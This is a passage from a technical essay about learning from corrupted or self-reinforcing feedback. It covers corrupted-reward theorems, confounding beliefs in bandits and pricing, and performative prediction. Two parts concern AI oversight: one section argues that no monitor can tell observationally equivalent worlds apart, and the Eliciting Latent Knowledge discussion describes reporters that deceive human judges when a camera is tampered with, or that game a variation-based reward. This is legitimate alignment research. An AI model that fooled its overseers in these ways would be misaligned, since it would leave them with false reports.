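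The same problem appeared in India and Germany. In India, *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found that the international version of the Facebook survey, with a median of 25,000 responses, was wrong by 37 points on average, while a survey with about 2,700 responses was wrong by 14. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 vaccination surveys with a benchmark and found that the confidence intervals of 29 missed it. If these were 95% intervals and the surveys had no bias, we would expect about two to miss it.

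### Calibration against corrupted labels

Engineers often judge a model's confidence by its *calibration*. If a model is calibrated, the outcomes it gives an 80% probability occur 80% of the time. Measuring this requires a record of the outcomes, and errors in the record make the measurement less reliable.

The clerk in the earlier example wrongly records a tenth of the non-responding subjects in a drug trial as responders. At a dose to which half of all subjects respond, the records will show a response rate of 55%. A model that predicts 55% is perfectly calibrated against these records, while the correct prediction of 50% appears too low. An engineer who adjusts the correct model to match the records will make it less accurate.

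Label errors do more damage when they all fall on one type of case. Suppose every example of some type has the wrong label, and a model learns to give those labels a probability of 99%. The model will appear almost perfectly calibrated on that type, but it will be wrong every time.

A learner's predictions of the feedback can also be calibrated when its beliefs about the truth are not. On the heavy scale, the next reading falls within the predicted range of 70 to 74 kg about 95% of the time, but the 95% interval for the person's weight almost always misses the true weight. Zhang and Li describe inference under drift as well calibrated, but in their linear simulation even the predictions of the feedback are overconfident. After 1,000 observations, the learner's 95% interval for the next reading would contain it only about 83% of the time.

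### Confident errors in language models

*False Fixed Points* (Okutomi, 2025) and *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (Okutomi, 2026) test whether language models' confident wrong answers are fragile enough for a small disturbance to expose them. Okutomi uses the term *stable miscalibration* for a confident wrong answer that persists under small disturbances.

Both papers use 532 factual questions with yes-or-no answers. When Okutomi required gpt-4.1-mini to answer every question and state its confidence, the model was right 64% of the time. On 21% of the questions, it gave a wrong answer with at least 80% confidence.

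Okutomi then gave questions from this set to three smaller models whose internal activity is open to inspection. The experiment added slight random noise to the numbers that represent each question inside the model, and measured how far the model's internal state moved in response. If confident errors were fragile, the state should have moved further on questions that gpt-4.1-mini had confidently got wrong than on those it had confidently got right. The 2026 paper compares 40 questions of each kind:

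| Model | Movement on confidently correct questions | Movement on confidently wrong questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.82 | 17.11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 14.98 | 15.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.51 | 4.51 |

*False Fixed Points* reports small differences of 2.2%, 6.1% and 0.4%, and the confidence intervals for all three include zero. The paper treats anything within 10% as practically equivalent, and by that standard the result for DeepSeek was inconclusive.

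This is weak evidence that confident errors are stable. The labels "confidently correct" and "confidently wrong" come from gpt-4.1-mini's answers, so Llama may have answered some of the "wrong" questions correctly. A test of the original idea would need to sort the questions by each model's own answers. The experiment also measured how far the internal state moved, which doesn't determine whether the answer changed. Okutomi compiled the questions without independent checks of the labels, so some of the supposed errors may be right answers marked wrong.

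The experiments give a reason not to treat stability as a sign of truth. A prompt that asked the model to check its evidence before answering reduced Llama's average movement from 16.97 to 10.15, but did not separate the two groups of questions. With gpt-4.1-mini, a similar prompt that also allowed the model to decline to answer cut confident errors from 21% of all questions to 6%. This was mainly because the model answered only 57% of the questions, and its accuracy on those rose only from 64% to 67%.

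Okutomi also tried to predict which of the 11 topics would benefit most from this prompt. The benefit had a correlation of 0.85 with the model's error rate on labelled questions and −0.07 with the uncertainty in its stated confidence. But with so few topics, the interval around −0.07 runs from −0.72 to 0.73, so stated confidence might still be a useful guide.

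## When no observation can separate reliable from unreliable feedback

The claim that a learner cannot tell faithful feedback from misleading feedback has three versions, and only the strongest implies that the learner cannot find the truth even in principle.

The weakest form of the claim, which Zhang and colleagues call local indistinguishability, concerns only a single experience. A thermometer stuck at 20°C seems to work on a mild day, but a week of identical readings would reveal the fault.

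Zhang and Li make the stronger assumption that no finite stretch of the record reveals instrument drift. This could mean two things. One is that, for a record of any given length, some drift is too slow to detect. In their simulation, the trend that is unmistakable after 1,000 observations has a *t*-value of only about 1.6 after 200, and chance alone would produce a value at least that large one time in ten. If the drift were ten times slower, the *t*-value would be only 1.8 after 1,000 observations but about 20 after 5,000. Every such drift eventually becomes detectable, but the learner doesn't know in advance how long that will take.

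The assumption may instead mean that a record of any length has exactly the same distribution with the drift as without it. Waiting would then never help, because the probabilities of all the finite stretches determine those of the entire record. The simulated drift does not meet this condition.

The strongest claim is that two possible worlds are observationally equivalent, meaning that they give the learner the same distribution of complete histories whatever it does. No experiment by the learner can then tell the two worlds apart. A driver who always uses one garage and cannot tell whether its bills are padded has a different problem, because a quote from another garage might settle the question.

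### One source and two unknowns

Suppose a farmer owns a distant field, and a neighbour reports each morning whether it rained there overnight. The neighbour says "yes" on 70% of mornings. Let *p* be the share of nights with rain and *a* the chance that a report is correct, and assume that nights are independent and that mistakes are equally likely on wet and dry nights. A "yes" is either a correct report of rain or a mistaken report of a dry night, so

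$$pa + (1-p)(1-a) = 0.7, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p = \frac{a-0.3}{2a-1}.$$

This is one equation with two unknowns. Each row of the table satisfies it:

| Neighbour's accuracy | Nights with rain | Chance of rain after a "yes" | Chance of rain after a "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 96% | 25% |
| 75% | 90% | 96% | 75% |
| 10% | 25% | 4% | 75% |

Ten years of reports would let us estimate the 70% to within about 1.5 percentage points but would give no evidence for one row over another. In all three rows, the reports are independent and have the same 70% chance of being "yes" every morning, so the whole history of reports has the same distribution.

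The reports do rule out an accuracy between 30% and 70%, which would require *p* to be below 0 or above 1. The true rate of rain must therefore be at least 70% or at most 30%. If the farmer also knows that the neighbour is right more often than not, the rate must be between 70% and 100%, but the farmer can't narrow it further from the reports.

The 90% and 10% rows are mirror images because replacing *a* with 1 − *a* and *p* with 1 − *p* leaves the equation unchanged. A source that is nearly always right gives the same pattern of reports as one that is nearly always wrong in a world where the opposite is true.

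### The paired-worlds proof

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, use the same kind of mirror image to prove a theorem about reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and receives rewards. Each state *s* of their world has a true reward R(*s*) between 0 and 1. A corruption function C turns this into the reward the agent observes:

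$$\hat R(s) = C_s(R(s)).$$

The agent never sees R or C. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing actions based on the states and observed rewards so far. The policy's *regret* is the expected true reward it loses over *t* steps compared with the best policy for someone who knew which world the agent was in. Its worst-case regret is its largest regret across all the worlds the agent might be in.

The theorem assumes that rewards lie on an evenly spaced scale from 0 to 1 and that every reward function and every corruption function is possible. Every policy then has at least half the greatest worst-case regret that any policy could have. The proof pairs each world with a partner:

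1. Take any world with true reward R and corruption C. Its partner has the same states and actions, but its true reward is 1 − R(*s*) and its corruption function is C⁻, where C⁻ₛ(*x*) = Cₛ(1 − *x*). The partner is possible because every reward function and corruption function is.
2. The observed reward in the partner is C⁻ₛ(1 − R(*s*)) = Cₛ(1 − (1 − R(*s*))) = Cₛ(R(*s*)), exactly as in the original.
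3. The policy therefore produces the same distribution of histories in both worlds and visits each state equally often. A visit that earns R(*s*) in the original earns 1 − R(*s*) in the partner. If the policy's expected total is G in the original, it is *t* − G in the partner.
4. Let M and *m* be the highest and lowest expected totals that any policy could earn in the original. The highest in the partner is *t* − *m*, since the worst policy for one world is the best for the other.
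5. The policy's regret is M − G in the original and (*t* − *m*) − (*t* − G) = G − *m* in the partner. These add up to M − *m*, so at least one of them is half of M − *m* or more.
6. M − *m* is also the greatest regret that any policy can have in the original. Choosing the world where this is largest gives the theorem.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower. Suppose the robot has 100 minutes to divide between standing in the shower and baking cakes, and observes a reward of 1 per minute for either. In one world, the true reward per minute is 1 for baking and 0 for the shower. In the other, these values are reversed, and the sensor misreports the reward for baking. If the robot spends *k* minutes in the shower, its regret is *k* in the first world and 100 − *k* in the second. It minimizes its worst-case regret by splitting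 its time equally, which gives a regret of 50 in either world, no better than tossing a coin each minute.

Everitt and colleagues do not find the theorem surprising, because allowing every corruption function removes any connection between true and observed rewards and leaves the agent nothing to learn from. The proof uses this assumption at the start, so the conclusion would not apply to an agent with good grounds for ruling out the partner world.

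### Two corrupt states are enough

A second theorem in the same work adds assumptions that make the agent's task much easier. Some states may be safe, meaning they have no corruption, and only a limited number of the other, "risky" states can be corrupt. The agent can reach every state and stay in any of them. High rewards are also common, with at least half of the risky states having a true reward of ½ or more and similar limits holding at other reward levels.

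Everitt and colleagues consider two Bayesian agents. One maximises the observed reward it expects. The other tries to allow for corruption by treating observed rewards as evidence and maximising the true reward it expects. There are sets of worlds that satisfy all the assumptions in which both agents have a worst-case regret, averaged over the long run, of

$$1 - \frac{1}{|S^{\text{risky}}|}$$

per step, where |S^risky| is the number of risky states. The greatest regret possible is 1 per step, so this is nearly as bad as it could be.

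In the construction with ten risky states, the observed rewards are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. After visiting every state, the agent settles on a favourite, say the state with an observed reward of 1. In one of the possible worlds, the true reward there is only 0.1, while the state that appears to be worth 0.1 is really worth 1. The agent stays in its favourite state and earns 0.9 less per step than it would in the best state. Only two states are corrupt, but the agent cannot tell which two, because it observes each state's reward only while in that state. Moving to a safe state would not help, since the safe states all have the lowest reward in this construction.

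The theorem assumes that the agent that allows for corruption has a prior that makes it strictly prefer one state to the others after seeing them all. Nearly all priors do this, though some very uniform ones do not. By definition, this agent maximizes expected true reward under its own prior. The theorem therefore shows only that an agent that does well on average can still do almost as badly as possible in some possible world, and receive no sign of it. It doesn't show that the agent does badly in a typical world.

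### What a monitor can detect

A monitor is any rule that uses a learner's history to determine whether to raise an alarm. If two worlds produce the same distribution of histories, they also produce the same distribution of alarms. A monitor that raises an alarm in 95% of runs with corrupt feedback will therefore also raise one in 95% of runs in the equivalent world where the learner's conclusion is correct. If the two worlds are equally likely, no monitor can identify the right one more than half the time.

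A monitor that looks inside the learner cannot tell equivalent worlds apart either. A network's weights, gradients and uncertainty result from the feedback it has received, its initial weights and the random numbers used in training, and the last two carry no information about which world the network is in. Having the monitor make the learner try different actions does not help, because the monitor's instructions become part of the policy, and equivalent worlds produce the same distribution of observations under every policy.

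Zhang built a limited version of such a pair in the same paper as the X-ray classifier. A program searched a simulated five-dimensional space whose true values Zhang knew. Zhang selected 19 runs in which the program wrongly ranked a broad, accessible region A above a narrow, remote region B. For each run, Zhang built a matching world with the same sampled locations and observations, but where A really was better. The program again ranked A above B in all 19, this time correctly. Zhang could tell the right rankings from the wrong ones only by comparing them with the true values.

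The results match by design, because the program produces the same ranking from the same records. But the two worlds are indistinguishable only on this finite record. With enough samples from regions A and B, the program could still tell them apart and find the truth.

### Proposition 1 of the January preprint

In the January preprint, Zhang and colleagues consider learners that rely only on instantaneous performance signals, such as the current reward, loss or gradient size. They assert in a proposition that, under their three conditions, some problems lead such a learner to settle on biased beliefs, perhaps while performing well. They call these beliefs "epistemically unrecoverable without access to exogenous reliability labels", meaning outside labels that mark which feedback is faithful. They explain the intuition in a paragraph but don't prove the proposition.

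The paired-worlds argument proves a strong reading of this claim. In one world, the true reward is R and all feedback is faithful, so ρ is always 1. In the other, the true reward is 1 − R, but the sensor inverts it, so the agent still observes R and ρ is always 0. A learner that settles on R in the first world settles on it just as smoothly in the second, where it is exactly wrong, and its observed rewards are equally good in both. Reliability labels would immediately distinguish the two worlds.

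However, this proof also applies to learners that use more than instantaneous signals, including one with a perfect memory and one equipped with the paper's Monitor-Trust-Regulator scheme. The scheme computes a trust weight from fluctuations in the learner's policy, and that weight has the same distribution in both worlds. If the weight is low enough to protect the learner from inverted rewards, it will hold the learner back just as much when the rewards are honest.

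Zhang and colleagues nevertheless present the proposition as a reason to use internal evidence that builds up slowly during training. They make this a design requirement, arguing that external labels would violate the learner's autonomy and "cannot address epistemic identifiability". This is hard to reconcile with the proposition. If a learner cannot recover from a wrong belief without external labels, internal evidence will not correct that belief.

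The conflict disappears if the claim means only that the beliefs are unrecoverable for a learner that considers each signal by itself. The intuition in the paper fits this reading, since it contrasts a naturally noisy world, where feedback has high variance and no bias, with deceptive feedback, which has low variance and a bias. A learner that kept a record of its feedback could measure the variance and tell the two apart. The internal remedy would then make sense, but the phrase about outside labels would have to be removed, because a memory would be enough.

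Zhang and colleagues' more cautious summary, that instantaneous performance signals alone can be insufficient, is correct on either reading. They also do not claim that internal signals suffice against a fully adaptive adversary, where the learner's dynamics may carry no usable information, and they say it is an open question when such signals are informative enough. But the problem in the paired worlds can arise without an adversary, for example if an engineer wires a reward signal with the wrong sign and never corrects it.

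### Two cases from alignment research

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers a machine that tries to learn what a person wants from what the person does. It describes the person by a reward function, which represents their wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into behaviour, including any mistakes and biases. Even if the machine knows what the person would do in every situation, it can't rule out any reward function, because for each one some planner would produce exactly that behaviour. In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls with a full house that only four tens can beat. She may want the money and think, from the cards, that Bob probably doesn't have the tens, or she may want Bob to win and think, from his confident play, that he does. Her behaviour in other games doesn't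 settle which is true, because interpreting it also requires an assumption about how rationally she acts.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe a similar problem with an AI system that guards a diamond. The system can predict what a security camera will show. Its designers train a *reporter* to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room, using only cases that humans can judge with confidence. One possible reporter translates what the system has worked out about the room into an honest answer. Another reports what a human would believe after watching the video. If the human judges make no mistakes in training, both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. If the judges do make mistakes, the reporter that simulates a human scores better because it reproduces them. Their answers differ when a thief tampers with the camera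 well enough to fool a human. The honest reporter then answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is safe. More training cases of the same kind would not show which reporter had been trained.

### Can priors or simplicity break the tie?

A Bayesian could reply that a learner need not treat equivalent worlds as equally plausible. In the rain example, the farmer might think the neighbour is much more likely to be right 90% of the time than wrong 90% of the time.

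A prior still gives an answer in such cases, but the evidence never tests it. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds between two worlds by the ratio of the probabilities they give to the history. For observationally equivalent worlds, that ratio is always 1. If the farmer starts with odds of 4 to 1 that the neighbour is accurate, the odds will still be 4 to 1 after a million reports. Another farmer who hears the same reports but starts with the opposite odds will never come to agree. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* describes weak identifiability as one obstacle to accurate beliefs about other agents. It treats errors in these beliefs, such as mistaking a serious threat for a bluff, as a possible cause of conflict.

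Priors are often based on simplicity, but such priors tend to favour the assumption that feedback is accurate, because a bias is one more thing to describe. For the bathroom scale that reads 2 kg too high, "72 kg and no bias" is simpler than the true explanation, "70 kg and a bias of 2 kg". A simplicity prior would also favour the honest world over the inverted one, which is right only if the rewards are honest.

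Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour is also an unreliable way to infer what they want. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any explanation has to generate the person's behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than a program for the behaviour itself. Some absurd explanations are barely longer than that program, such as that the person wants nothing and simply behaves this way, or that they want to do exactly whatever they do. Reversing both the reward and the planner in an explanation also takes little extra code, which gives a person who wants the opposite and is correspondingly bad at getting it. The results still hold when the measure of complexity includes running time.

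This argument has a gap. Armstrong and Mindermann treat two explanations as comparably simple if their lengths differ by less than some constant. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so a ten-bit difference gives odds of about 1,000 to 1. That might be enough to favour a person's real wants over their opposite. But differences this small depend on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could devise a language in which the right explanation has the shortest code. They also argue, informally, that the right explanation is much more complex than the absurd ones because it must specify the details of human bias. If so, a small advantage over its opposite would not make it the simplest explanation.

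Favouring simpler reporters can select the honest one in some versions of the diamond problem. To simulate a human, a reporter needs a model of how humans reason, while an honest reporter only has to find how the system represents things like the diamond. Christiano and colleagues explain that honesty may therefore be simpler if the system's own model of the world is small. But if that model is huge and unlike a human's, translating it into human terms can be more complex than simulating a human. They are more hopeful about penalising computation time, because an honest reporter can reuse work the system has already done. This could still fail if the training questions are easy enough for the simulator to answer with little computation. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses another proposal, which is to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the system's internal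 state. A dishonest reporter could satisfy this by using that state as a random seed to choose among the stories a human would find consistent with the video.

People often agree about what others want, even though they can observe only behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, not learned from observation, about what others are likely to want and what behaviour is reasonable. They call these *normative assumptions* and suggest building some into the machine. The machine could then choose between explanations that fit the behaviour equally well, but whether it chose correctly would depend on whether the assumptions were true.

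A prior is better justified when it comes from evidence outside the tied record. Suppose the farmer had a rain gauge in the field last year and found that the neighbour was right on 90% of both wet and dry nights. If the neighbour's accuracy has not changed, the 70% of "yes" reports now implies rain on 75% of nights. The gauge and the assumption of unchanged accuracy supply the missing second equation. Similarly, an agent could avoid the limits set by the corrupted-reward theorems if it could check one state's reward from enough other states.

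## When the learner's beliefs shape its own data

A learner that acts on its beliefs can affect its evidence in two ways. Its beliefs may determine what it samples, as when someone who thinks a restaurant is bad stops eating there. This can leave the learner with the wrong choice even if all its feedback is honest. Its beliefs may also change the feedback itself, as when diners see a restaurant's current score before adding their own rating, which can turn a small bias into a large one.

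### Honest feedback and a wrong choice

Suppose a learner chooses repeatedly between two options. It knows option A pays off half the time. Option B pays off 60% of the time, but the learner doesn't know this and starts with a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After *s* successes and *f* failures with B, its estimate of B's rate is (*s* + 1)/(*s* + *f* + 2). It always takes the option that looks better, and takes B when they look equally good, so it tries B first.

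The first try of B fails with probability 0.4. If it does, the estimate for B falls to one third, A looks better, and the learner never tries B again. A's payoffs carry no information about B, so the estimate stays at one third.

The learner drops B as soon as failures outnumber successes, which can happen even after an early success. The chance that it ever happens is 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, so most such learners end up with the worse option and lose a tenth of a payoff per round from then on.

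The learner has settled on the wrong choice even though none of the feedback was false. It is not confident in that choice, because after its single failure it still gives a 25% chance that B is better than A. Anyone who looked at its error bar for B would see how little it knew.

The lock-in can be much more extreme when several options are unknown. *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (2026) considers a learner that tries every option once and then always takes the one with the best average so far, and proves that if exactly one option succeeds on its first try, the learner keeps choosing it forever. That option's average stays above zero however often it fails later, while the others stay at zero. The learner could therefore permanently choose an option that succeeds 1% of the time over one that succeeds 90% of the time.

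Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, show when a learner of this kind can get stuck. This depends on whether there is a *decoy*, a false account of the payoffs that makes an inferior option look best and correctly predicts what that option pays. In the example, "B pays 40%" is a decoy. It makes A look best and correctly predicts A's payoffs, so taking A never produces evidence against it. If the learner considers finitely many accounts and starts with one sample of each option, it gets stuck with positive, though possibly very small, probability whenever a decoy exists. If there is no decoy, the average loss per round goes to zero. There would be no decoy in the example if the learner knew that the two rates add up to 110%, because it could then work out B's rate from A's.

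A learner that plans ahead has a reason to try B again, since the result might improve its later choices. Whether it should depends on how much it values the future. After the first failure, another try of B costs one sixth of a payoff on average (1/2 − 1/3). Knowing B's exact rate would be worth an average of 1/24 of a payoff in each later round. If each round counts δ times as much as the one before, the total value of that knowledge is

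$$\frac{1}{24}\cdot\frac{\delta}{1-\delta},$$

which is less than one sixth whenever δ is below 0.8. A sufficiently impatient learner is therefore right, given what it knows, to abandon the better option after one failure.

*A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) brought this problem into economics. Its seller chooses among a finite set of prices without knowing how customers will respond, and may never find out even when following the best possible policy. Economists call this *incomplete learning*. It depends on discounting future payoffs. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) cites Kelly's 1981 proof that the corresponding optimal rule learns completely when future payoffs count as much as present ones.

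An optimal policy can still fail to learn, because it is optimal on average over all the markets the seller considered possible at the start. *Dynamic Pricing under Finite Space Demand Uncertainty* (2012) notes that a seller may only ever experience one of those markets.

The same trap exists in online advertising. In *Learning to bid and bundle* (2026), a retailer's program learns how many clicks its advertisements attract. If it ever estimates that bidding for advertising space isn't worthwhile, it bids zero and learns nothing more about clicks until its next positive bid.

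### Beliefs at which new data stop being informative

A learner can also keep collecting data and learn nothing from them. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, give an example with a seller who knows that one of two demand curves is correct. At price *p*, the chance that a customer buys is either

$$1.4 - 0.9p \quad\text{or}\quad 0.8 - 0.3p.$$

The best price is 0.78 for the first, steeper curve and 1.33 for the second. The two curves cross at a price of 1, where both give a 50% chance of a sale.

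Now suppose the seller gives the flatter curve a probability of two thirds. Averaged over the two curves, the chance of a sale is 1 − 0.5*p*, so the price with the highest expected revenue is exactly 1. At that price, a sale is equally likely under both curves, so neither a sale nor a refusal changes the seller's belief, and the next price is also 1. Harrison and colleagues call this kind of belief a *confounding belief*.

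The seller can start with a different belief and still end up at two thirds. Harrison and colleagues prove that when both curves are straight lines and the seller always maximises immediate revenue, the belief can approach the confounding value but never cross it. If the seller starts by giving each curve a 50% chance, the belief always ends at two thirds when the flatter curve is correct. When the steeper curve is correct, the belief ends there half the time, and otherwise the seller discovers the truth.

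This seller also knows that the question is still open, but loses revenue by leaving it unresolved. In simulations, the seller lost the ideal revenue from about 27 customers over the first 500, and the loss kept growing at the same rate. A seller who always kept the price at least 0.2 away from the uninformative price lost the ideal revenue from only about 7 customers, even after 10,000 customers.

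Whether such a trap exists depends on the pair of curves. With another pair, Harrison and colleagues find that the uninformative price is 0.95, but the seller's best price jumps from 0.87 to 3.12 as the belief passes 54%. The seller therefore never chooses the uninformative price and quickly learns which curve is right.

Groups can become confounded too. Danenberg and Wolitzky (2026), in *Sequential Social Learning from Outcomes*, describe parents who see how many local children get sick but not how many were vaccinated. For example, a dangerous disease might strike 40% of unvaccinated children and 10% of vaccinated ones, while a milder one strikes 20% and 4%. If 80% of parents vaccinate against the dangerous disease and 25% against the mild one, 16% of children get sick in either case. The next parent then can't tell from the illness rate which disease it is.

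Better private information can make this more likely. If all parents rely on the same public advice, each can work out how many others vaccinate and interpret the illness rate accordingly. If parents have accurate sources of their own, the vaccination rate depends on the disease, and the effect of vaccination on the illness rate can cancel out the effect of the disease itself. In Danenberg and Wolitzky's model, learning succeeds from any starting belief when private information is poor, but fails from a range of starting beliefs when it is accurate. Families still benefit from private information once it is so accurate that they no longer need to learn from one another.

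### Wrong beliefs that become firm

The learners described so far are uncertain and would report that uncertainty. A learner can also hold a firm wrong belief because it started with one. The economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine introduced the concept of *self-confirming equilibrium* in 1993. In such an equilibrium, each player acts optimally given their beliefs, which are correct about everything their actions let them observe but may be wrong about anything else. For example, a learner convinced that option B has a 30% reward rate will always choose A, and A's rewards will match the learner's expectations.

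A learner's belief can also grow firmer with more data if the learner assumes a false connection between the options. Suppose it starts out not knowing A's rate but takes for granted that B's rate is 20 percentage points lower. After 10,000 tries of A, it knows A's rate to within about one point. It also believes that B's rate is 30%, to the same precision, though it has never tried B.

*Berk-Nash equilibrium*, which Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo defined in 2016, extends the idea to learners with a wrong model of the feedback they do receive. Berk's theorem says that beliefs concentrate on whatever value in the model best fits the data. When the learner's actions affect the data, the best-fitting value may change as the belief does. An equilibrium is a belief that best fits the data it leads the learner to collect. For a learner certain of ω, the condition is

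$$D\big(P_\omega \,\|\, \hat P_\omega(\cdot\,|\,\omega)\big) \le D\big(P_\omega \,\|\, \hat P_\omega(\cdot\,|\,\omega')\big) \quad\text{for every } \omega'.$$

Here *P*_ω is the actual distribution of the feedback when the learner acts on ω, the hatted terms are the distributions its model predicts under each possible value, and *D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

*Stability and Robustness in Misspecified Learning Models* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2019) illustrates this with a seller who is wrong about how strongly price affects demand. Suppose a customer buys at price *p* with probability 0.9 − 0.3*p*. The seller doesn't know the intercept, 0.9, and firmly believes that the slope is 0.6 rather than 0.3. In equilibrium, the seller believes the intercept is 1.2, charges 1 and expects to sell to 1.2 − 0.6 = 60% of customers. The actual share is 0.9 − 0.3, also 60%.

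Each new customer makes this seller more confident. Frick and colleagues prove that if the seller considers a fine enough range of intercepts, its belief ends up arbitrarily close to the equilibrium value wherever it starts. The seller earns 0.60 per customer, but a price of 1.5 would earn 0.675.

Trying other prices would not necessarily help. At a price of 1.5, the seller expects to sell to 30% of customers but would actually sell to 45%. This gap could expose the mistake, but only if the seller were willing to doubt the slope. A seller who remained certain of the slope would attribute the extra sales to an even higher intercept, somewhere between 1.2 and 1.35, which is further from the true value of 0.9.

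A problem may have several Berk-Nash equilibria, and the learner will not necessarily reach all of them. Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2021) ask which ones attract beliefs that start nearby, in *Belief Convergence under Misspecified Learning*, a later version of the same work. They call certainty in a value *locally stable* if, for any probability below one, beliefs that start close enough to it converge to it with at least that probability. It is *unstable* if beliefs that start nearby always eventually move away. Every locally stable certainty is a Berk-Nash equilibrium, but some equilibria are unstable.

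A manager's opinion of a new employee can have two locally stable values, both wrong. Suppose the manager assumes that a strong employee succeeds on 70% of projects and a weak one on 30%, and considers no other possibilities. This employee succeeds on 60% of projects with help and 40% without. The manager helps people who seem strong and forgets to allow for the help. If the manager leans towards "strong", the employee gets help and succeeds 60% of the time, which is closer to 70% than to 30%, so the opinion grows firmer. Leaning towards "weak" is also self-reinforcing, because without help the success rate is 40%. Starting from even odds, 60 successes in 100 projects would give the manager odds of about 23 million to 1 that the employee is strong.

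Frick and colleagues' test for local stability looks at the odds in favour of a rival belief. For a manager who thinks the employee is strong, a success multiplies the odds of "weak" by 3/7 and a failure multiplies them by 7/3. These odds grow by 19% per project on average, because occasional runs of failures make them very large. But their fourth root shrinks by 2% on average:

$$0.6\left(\tfrac{3}{7}\right)^{1/4} + 0.4\left(\tfrac{7}{3}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.98.$$

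If some positive power of the odds shrinks in this way for every rival and every belief close enough to certainty, that certainty is locally stable. The calculation also gives an upper limit on the chance of escape. If the odds against "weak" have reached 10,000 to 1, the fourth root of the odds for it is 0.1, so the chance of ever returning to even odds is at most 10%.

Some learners collect weaker evidence as they become more confident, and for them even a tiny mistake can be disastrous. Frick and colleagues' example is a person who learns about their own ability ω from feedback. Good news arrives with probability *r* + γω, where γ is the precision of the feedback the person seeks out and *r* is the rate of good news that has nothing to do with ability. Suppose the person underestimates *r* by 0.01 and credits the extra praise to ability. At a given precision, the ability that best fits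 the feedback is too high by

$$\frac{0.01}{\gamma}.$$

The error is only 0.02 when γ = 0.5, but it grows to 0.2 when γ = 0.05 and to 1, the whole length of a scale from 0 to 1, when γ = 0.01. If getting precise feedback takes no effort, the person keeps seeking it and a small bias does little harm. If it takes even a little effort, the person seeks less of it as they become more certain. Frick and colleagues prove that the belief then converges to the highest ability on the scale, whatever the true ability is, even where an unbiased person would have learned correctly.

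### When feedback echoes the belief

A website's restaurant scores show how beliefs can enter the feedback directly. Let θ* be the average rating that diners would give if nothing influenced them. The site displays its current estimate θₜ, and diners adjust their ratings towards it, so that a share λ of each rating echoes the display. The design of the form also raises every rating by a constant *b*. If the site replaces its score each month with the average of the new ratings, then

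$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta^* + \lambda\,\theta_t + b.$$

Subtracting θ* from both sides shows that each month's error is λ times the previous error plus *b*. A score that starts out correct is wrong by *b* after one month, by *b* + λ*b* after two, and so on. If λ is at least 0 and less than 1, the sum converges and the score settles at

$$\theta_\infty = \theta^* + \frac{b}{1-\lambda}.$$

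With λ = 0.8 and *b* = 0.1, the final error is 0.5, five times the bias in the form. The error is already about 0.45 after ten months.

| Share of feedback that echoes the belief | Final error when *b* = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 0.99 | 10 |

(A real five-star scale would keep the last of these errors smaller.) At λ = 1, the score would rise by 0.1 every month without settling.

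An echo alone does not create a lasting error. If *b* is zero, the score converges to θ* for any λ below 1, though slowly if λ is large. The bias is amplified because the form adds 0.1 to the whole rating, including the part that repeats last month's inflated score. If the bias affected only the diners' own share of the rating, the final error would be just *b*. Many loops are therefore harmless or only slow convergence. A learner that trusts sources more when they agree with it creates a similar echo.

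In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) review the general theory of such loops, in which using a model θ leads to a distribution of data *D*(θ). The model is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower loss on *D*(θ). It is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower loss when each is evaluated on the data that result from its own use. A stable model need not be optimal, because another model might lead to data that are easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, since the data they produce give no reason to change them.

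Their survey includes a theorem on when repeated retraining reaches a stable point. The loss must curve upwards at a rate of at least γ, and its gradient must change by at most β for each unit of change in the data. Retraining then converges to a single stable point if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta},$$

where ε is the most that the data distribution can shift per unit of change in the model. For the restaurant score with squared error, γ and β are equal and ε is the size of λ, so the condition is that λ lies between −1 and 1. A negative λ describes predictions that defeat themselves. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mention traffic forecasts, which send drivers to any road that they describe as clear. With λ = −0.5, the loop reduces the error from a bias of 0.1 to about 0.07.

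In this theory, a model is judged by how well it predicts the data that follow, but it can predict them well and still be wrong about θ*. In the restaurant example, the stable score is also performatively optimal, assuming that the scatter in ratings doesn't depend on the display. It predicts the next month's average perfectly and is still 0.5 too high. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, however predictions affect the data, but adds that such predictions are often undesirable. A forecaster can be accurate by learning what people will do or by steering them towards its forecast.

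Predictive policing is the best-known worry of this kind. In a simple model, two districts have equal crime and start with one recorded incident each. Each day the police send their only patrol to one district, chosen at random with probability proportional to its recorded incidents so far, and the patrol records one incident wherever it goes. Over time, the first district's share of the records settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

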